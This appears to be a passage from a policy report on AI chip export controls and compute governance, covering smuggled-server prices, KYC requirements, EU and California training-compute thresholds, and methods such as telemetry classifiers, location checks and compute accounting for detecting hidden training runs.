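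The November rule has already disrupted some of these plans. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that some bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project and that ByteDance may drop the deal. The estimates don't yet show whether developers in ByteDance's position give up the compute or get it another way.

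### From $570,000 to $3 million for the same server

In October 2026, a B300 system cost $2.8 million in China, about 4.7 times the $600,000 that buyers paid elsewhere. TechRadar, citing the Financial Times, calls the system a "rack", but it is almost certainly a server with eight B300s. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story from April, gives $550,000 as the US price of such a server. A true rack has 72 chips, which would cost only $8,333 each at $600,000 per rack. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* also calls a system with eight B200s a "rack".

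The gap was once much smaller. The table also draws on two retellings of a November 2026 Washington Post report: The Insider's *WP* and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

| Date | Server | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Eight B200s | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 | 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
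| Late 2025 | Eight B300s | About $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | Eight B300s | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| September 2026 | Eight B300s | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 3.3–4 | The Insider |
| October 2026 | Eight B300s | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 | TechRadar |
| November 2026 | Eight B300s | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6.8 | Ferreira |

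In late 2025 a smuggled server cost only about 14% more than a lawful one, a markup close to the price of laundering money. Smugglers must have been getting past the sellers' checks cheaply. Dealers' sources told Reuters that supply dried up after March 2026, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro. Server prices outside China barely changed, so growing worldwide demand for AI can't explain most of the increase in the price of smuggled servers. The timing is the best evidence so far that enforcement makes smuggling harder.

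A price gap can also have causes other than scarcity. Demand grew quickly in China, where three AI developers reported that use of their models had risen six- or sevenfold within a few months. Buyers were also unsure whether they would get the H200s that both governments had approved. Each middleman adds a margin, and sellers want compensation for the risk of prison. Some of the latest figures are only asking prices, and the Post's reporters could not verify that the B300 servers on offer existed, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. A quote for one server may also be higher than the price per server in an order of a hundred. But Nvidia doesn't service smuggled machines, which should make them worth less.

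A large price gap shows that access is expensive, but many chips may still be getting through. Suppose 1,000 servers a month reach China and sell for $1 million each. Demand then grows until buyers would take 3,000 a month at that price, but smugglers can bring in only 1,500. The price rises even though 50% more servers are arriving.

Rental prices are just as easy to misread. Low prices in China don't prove that the export controls failed, because the chips may have been bought before the controls began. In 2024 eight A100s cost about $6 an hour to rent in China and $10 in the United States, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*, but ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had lawfully bought almost 200,000 A100s before the controls. By June 2026 renting was often at least as expensive in China as in the United States (Dagens PS's *Förbjudna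 Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden*).

### When sales move to the neighbors

Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first three months of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The increase looks suspicious, but trade totals alone don't explain it.

Suppose a supplier's yearly sales to a restricted country fall from $10 billion to $2 billion after a KYC requirement begins, while its sales to neighboring countries rise from $1 billion to $9 billion. Buyers in the neighboring countries may be sending the servers on to the restricted country. They may also be renting them lawfully to developers there, or building data centers for their own banks and American cloud companies. The sales totals would be the same in each case, but other data would differ.

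| Further data | Diversion | Lawful rental | Ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers in the neighbors' data centers | Many missing | Present | Present |
| Electricity use | Too low for the servers imported | High enough | High enough |
| Customers paying for compute | Few, or invented | Mostly from the restricted country | Mostly from elsewhere |
| Sales to similar countries far away | No similar rise | No similar rise | Similar rise |

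Electricity is probably the easiest of these to check. The extra $8 billion buys 16,000 servers at $500,000 each. If each draws 14 kilowatts, together they need 224 megawatts. If the data centers' consumption rises by only 50 megawatts, fewer than 3,600 of the servers can be running. The others may have left the country or still be in their boxes.

Rental is harder to tell from ordinary growth, because the chips are present and running in both cases. An investigator needs to know who the customers are, and the main source is the data centers' own KYC files. If a developer rents through a local company that looks independent, those files will show ordinary growth. Outsiders mostly can't see even honest providers' files. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

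Company accounts can also mislead about where servers went. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that figure is based on where Nvidia sent the bill, and CNA notes that it includes some of Nvidia's sales to Taiwan and China.

### Before and after a KYC requirement

No published study seems to compare how much compute reached restricted users before and after a KYC requirement. The closest thing to a test is Nvidia's stricter vetting of Asian buyers, which *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July. The new checks concentrated on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, so a researcher could compare shipments to those countries with shipments to countries where Nvidia changed its vetting less. The vetting could explain why black-market prices doubled between April and September, but prices had begun to rise months before, and US prosecutors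 were pursuing smugglers over the same period.

Without such a comparison, we can't tell how many refused buyers gave up, bought elsewhere or rented instead. If 100,000 fewer chips were smuggled and Chinese companies rented 100,000 more, the checks would have changed where the chips were located and perhaps made access to them easier to cut off, but the developers would have as much compute as before.

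The November 2026 rule would be a better test because it has a clear starting date and covers rental. But a researcher would also need to know how much compute Chinese companies were renting before 19 November. King knows of no provider that gives this figure to the public or to the US government. Providers may be able to reconstruct it from old contracts and bills, at least for the customers whose real names they knew.

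## Conditions on training runs compared with conditions on persons

A developer can hide its identity by using a foreign holding company, but this doesn't change how much computing it needs to train a large model. Some governments therefore attach duties to the training run. A developer whose run exceeds a certain size has to report it, test the model or publish its safety plans, and it can't avoid these duties by changing its owners or moving its head office. But the government can enforce them only if it finds out about the run.

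### Estimating the size of a run

The trigger is usually the total number of FLOP in the run. A developer can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, which it counts in tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words):

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the chips first run the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then work backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The total is about six operations per parameter.

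PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the European Commission, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP matches the formula:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) also describe how to estimate a training run's compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the utilization (the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice). In another of the guidelines' examples, a developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours and the run came to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the H100's top speed for 16-bit numbers, about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the total would have been 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so utilization must have been about 49%.

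The developer knows the parameter and token counts and the cloud provider knows the chip-hours, so a regulator can compare the two estimates of training compute. Suppose a developer reports 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP but its provider billed it for 370,000 H100-hours. The chips would have run at only 6% of their top speed, and the regulator should ask what else they were used for.

### The thresholds in law

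The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or expecting to meet it, and must explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against cyberattacks (Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*). A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose (the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models*).

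California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes compute used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers that exceed the threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act appears to use the same compute threshold.

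The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the order covered clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough links between machines. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H200s, more than 130 times as many as the November 2026 export rule allows restricted companies to use without a license.

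The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has since rescinded, also used the figure of 10^26. It would have required a company to get a license to export the weights of a model from a training run of that size, unless the weights were already published. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not think any model met the criteria yet.

The thresholds now in force put duties on the developer, not on the company that sells or rents out the chips, and they don't forbid anyone to train a model. They also rely on the developer's own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical mechanism for verifying those figures in either the EU or the United States.

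A condition on a training run can also be met on paper only. A developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.1 × 10^25. The chip-hours billed would imply 40% utilization under the false figure and 49% under the true one. Both rates are plausible, so nobody could tell from the bill that the report was false.

### Capacity held and computation done

The export rule's threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP limits how much computing power restricted companies can have available, and 758 H200s are just above it. If each chip performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and reaches 40% utilization, together they can do this much in 90 days:

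758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens. The same chips would take about 386 days to reach the EU threshold and 10.6 years to reach California's, which is 10^26. Reaching them in 90 days would take about 3,250 chips for the EU threshold and 32,500 for California's.

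A restricted company can stay below either limit while exceeding the other. The table covers the case where the company rents the chips in one data center abroad and no other part of the export rules applies.

| H200s | Days | Computation (FLOP) | Above the export threshold? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | 90 | 2.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 757 | 400 | 1.04 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
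| 5,000 | 2 | 3.4 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 90 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

With 757 chips and enough time, the company can train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk without anyone needing an export license.

Both rules may still suit their purposes. A government that wants to keep a rival short of compute has to limit capacity, because the rival also needs chips to run its finished models, and a training threshold doesn't count that use. A government that fears a dangerous model has less reason to care whether training took a month or a year. The capacity limit slows large runs but doesn't prohibit them, though in practice few developers would spend 13 months on one run, since better models would probably appear before they finished.

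### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud provider's billing and usage records are probably enough to measure a customer's compute and to recognize some kinds of work. But without the customer's code and data, a provider can't verify what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A provider's records also cover only its own machines.

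Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a monitor can recognize training. They read nine measurements a second from each chip, such as its power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Their 1,404 test runs covered nine models of Nvidia chip and included training, finished models answering requests, and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A statistical classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

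They also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the classifier in response. To imitate a trick new to a regulator, they trained the classifier without one type of disguise, then tested it on that type. Accuracy averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including disguises built with knowledge of the classifier, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest types. The method therefore works well against careless customers but cannot be relied on to catch determined ones.

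False alarms could also be a problem. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training, and it caught 98.9% of those that were. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 clusters whose operators say they only run finished models, and 10 of the operators are lying:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.989 = 9.9
- false alarms: 990 × 0.0306 = 30.3

Three out of four alarms would be false. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it automatically cuts off a customer. Repeating the measurement would help less than one might hope, because a harmless job that looks like training today will probably look like training tomorrow.

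The classifier also needs measurements that haven't been falsified. A customer who rents chips usually can't alter what the provider reads from them, but an owner who controls the whole machine can send the regulator invented readings or a recording of a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to get around this by measuring from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded five-second samples while it worked with 17 language models and on 25 other kinds of task. Their classifier distinguished training, running a finished model and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

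The classifier was also tested on each of four disguises after training on examples of the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the remaining one 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised that last figure to at least 98%, but the rule was designed with this disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method would detect new disguises.

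The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. If a large run slowed by the same amount, 758 H200s would need 537 to 1,257 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, instead of 386. Monitoring could therefore make secret training more expensive even without detecting it. But the tests used a single chip and fairly small models. A probe is also useful only if the regulator can install it and make sure nobody tampers with it.

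*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a remote alternative for machines the regulator can't trust. This method measures how long certain tasks take and how much memory is available, since other work on the chip affects both. None of these methods shows who the model is for.

### Checking where the chips are

Suppliers and governments can also check whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten checks they think could be running within about a year. They rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high, KYC checks as medium, and comparisons of a customer's declared use with its line of business as low. These ratings are their judgments, not results of field tests.

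One method they rate highly, but describe as new to export controls, measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server nearby. The chip proves its identity cryptographically, and physics limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most this far away:

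5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 km

Johor is well within that distance. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. The method also can't locate a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on its way to a customer.

Inspections can fail as well. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants placed non-working replicas of servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, where inspectors expected the real ones. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work. They also suggest asking buyers to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a buyer who has already sold them can't do.

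Location checks don't show who is using the chips, so Avellar and Grunewald also propose auditing how much capacity cloud providers make available to each customer. Such an audit could be used to enforce the November rule, though it would still depend on the provider knowing who its customers are.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

It is harder to prove that a large run did not happen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which the operator produces a certificate of the chip-hours each job took, and an inspector compares the total with the number of chips in the building. Any large run the operator leaves out will appear as missing hours.

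Suppose a data center has 10,000 H200s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. Once the operator has accounted for more than 14.6 million chip-hours, or 68%, too few remain for a hidden run of that size. But a run can continue into the next quarter. If 2.1 million chip-hours are unaccounted for each quarter, they add up to 8.4 million in a year, which is enough for the run. The inspector also has to know about every chip, and estimates of the number of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million.

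The operator could lie about what a job was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust, to see whether the result is the same. It also suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them, so that they can run finished models but can't easily train a large one together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that produces a receipt for each job without revealing the job's contents.

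Most methods for checking conditions on training runs are still only proposals. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that creates a signed record of the model, data and settings used in training, but so far it supports only modest tasks with tables and images. Such a record can prove that a particular run took place on that system, but it can't prove that the developer trained nothing elsewhere.

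Hidden training runs would be much harder if each chip counted its operations in a way its owner couldn't alter. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full mechanism, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If they started at the end of 2026, it would be in general use between 2032 and 2034.

### What a run threshold misses

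Egan and Heim already worried about developers dividing a run among several providers. Doing so doesn't change the developer's duty under the EU or California thresholds, but it makes a false report harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that such runs are detectable if every provider can recognize training on its own machines. The providers would also have to combine what they know, which would be difficult if the customer used a different front company at each one.

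A developer that owns its chips, as some of the largest do, has no outside provider to count the chip-hours it uses. The companies most likely to exceed a threshold may therefore be the ones whose training runs are hardest to verify independently. This matters more for a secret government project than for a well-known company, whose employees, electricity supplier and published models are other sources of evidence.

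Dangerous work can also stay below the threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts revise thresholds regularly and lower them when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. That would keep the threshold relevant, but it would also apply to more developers each year.

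Others can build on a finished model without repeating the original training run. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, under the EU guidelines someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 129 days on 758 H200s. Most modifications, including some that could remove a model's safeguards, need far less.

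The EU's duties also apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialized biology model falls outside them whatever its size.

### Persons, declared uses and runs

Conditions on training runs and conditions on persons leave different gaps. A declared use resembles both, since it concerns what the chips will compute but is usually supported only by a statement from the customer.

| | Condition on a person | Declared use | Condition on a run |
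|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker tests | Identity, headquarters, owners | Whether the stated purpose is allowed and plausible | Amount of computation |
| When | Before the sale, and later if the seller checks again | Before the sale, and later only with monitoring | During or after the run |
| Who holds the evidence | The customer, company registers, banks | Mostly the customer | The developer, and any provider it rents from |
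| An empty pass | A new holding company with genuine papers | A true statement about only part of the work | A figure just below the threshold, or a run divided among providers |
| Whom it catches wrongly | Harmless companies with a restricted parent | Honest customers whose plans change | Developers of large but harmless models |

Screening customers can allow a trusted one to train a dangerous model and block an excluded one from harmless work. For example, a Chinese hospital group might rent 800 H200s in Norway for two weeks to train a model that finds tumors in scans. The run would take about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU threshold, but the chips' supplier would need an export license if it knew about the rental.

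There is a reasonable argument for applying the export rule to the hospital group when the aim is to limit a country's total compute, because the group might train other models or pass the capacity on to a military laboratory. The argument is weaker when the aim is to prevent dangerous models, since the government could then examine the training run instead.

A company could declare, for example, that it is using the compute for a commercial recommender system, which the November rule exempts. Comparing the declaration with the company's line of business would confirm only that it has such a system. Detecting training wouldn't expose a false declaration either, because recommenders also have to be trained. The monitor would have to distinguish a recommender from a language model, and neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested that.

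More detailed monitoring might show what a customer is computing. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that distinguishes families of finished models with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, so no provider would run it continuously. An inspector could use something like it for spot checks, as long as the operator didn't know when to expect them.

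### Misuse that needs hardly any compute

A criminal who wants a chatbot to write fraudulent emails can use an existing model through a website or download one with published weights, so he doesn't have to train anything. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^16 operations to produce a million tokens, enough text for several novels. One H200 at 10% utilization can do that in about ten minutes.

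Adapting such a model also takes little compute. By the formula above, training it further on 100 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H200s can do in under two hours at 40% utilization. This is less than 1/500,000 of the EU threshold, and no sensible KYC requirement for large buyers of compute would apply to a run that small.

Someone who steals the weights of a leading model doesn't need to buy compute for a training run either. They only need enough chips to run the model.

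Companies that offer finished models are better placed to stop this kind of misuse because they can see what users ask for, whereas the company that owns the chips usually can't. That opportunity to stop misuse is lost once a developer publishes the model's weights. Heim and colleagues left services that offer finished models outside their scheme for compute providers, although they thought some of the same methods might work there.

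Large compute purchases are necessary mainly for training a leading model from scratch and for running one for millions of users. A state that wants its own AI industry needs to do both. An attacker running thousands of copies of a model at once might also need hundreds of chips for a while. KYC requirements for large buyers are therefore much better suited to slowing down a rival country than to preventing everyday misuse. They can help against dangerous models mostly by affecting who develops the next one.

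### When to use which condition

When a government objects to a user regardless of what the user does with the chips, it should rely mainly on conditions on persons. A military laboratory can do harmful work with 50 chips, and a run threshold low enough to cover that work would also cover thousands of universities and startups. Identity checks also happen before the sale, when a refusal can still keep the chips from the buyer, whereas a developer whose run passes 10^25 FLOP has already had the chips for months.

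Conditions on training runs are better when the danger comes from the model. They apply to companies at home and in friendly countries too, and they don't treat a developer as suspect because of where its parent company is based. They also affect very few people, since hardly anyone can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. But as long as developers report their own figures, these conditions depend on honesty about as much as KYC checks do.

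BIS combined both kinds of condition in a May 2025 policy statement. It warned suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a data center anywhere would use their chips to train models for companies headquartered in China, because the models might serve weapons or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that a foreign company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List. A supplier had to consider who the model was for, what it might do and whether the chips would be used for training, but could see none of this for itself. The policy set no minimum size for the training run.

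A cloud provider could combine the two kinds of condition more effectively, because it can compare what a customer said with what the chips do. In its contract, the provider could ask the customer to declare things it can measure, such as whether the customer will train models or only run them, on how many chips, and for how long. If the measurements didn't match the declaration, the provider would ask for an explanation and check the customer's ownership again. An honest customer could then clear up a false alarm with an email or two.

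This would help detect changes after the sale, such as Ellery Compute's switch from the bank and the university to the developer in Shenzhen. If the first two customers mostly ran finished models, the chips' power use would change noticeably when the developer began to train. Ellery would already know about the change but might prefer not to tell anyone, so the measurements would have to go to somebody who doesn't profit from the rental, such as an independent auditor. The supplier could make that a condition of selling Ellery more chips.
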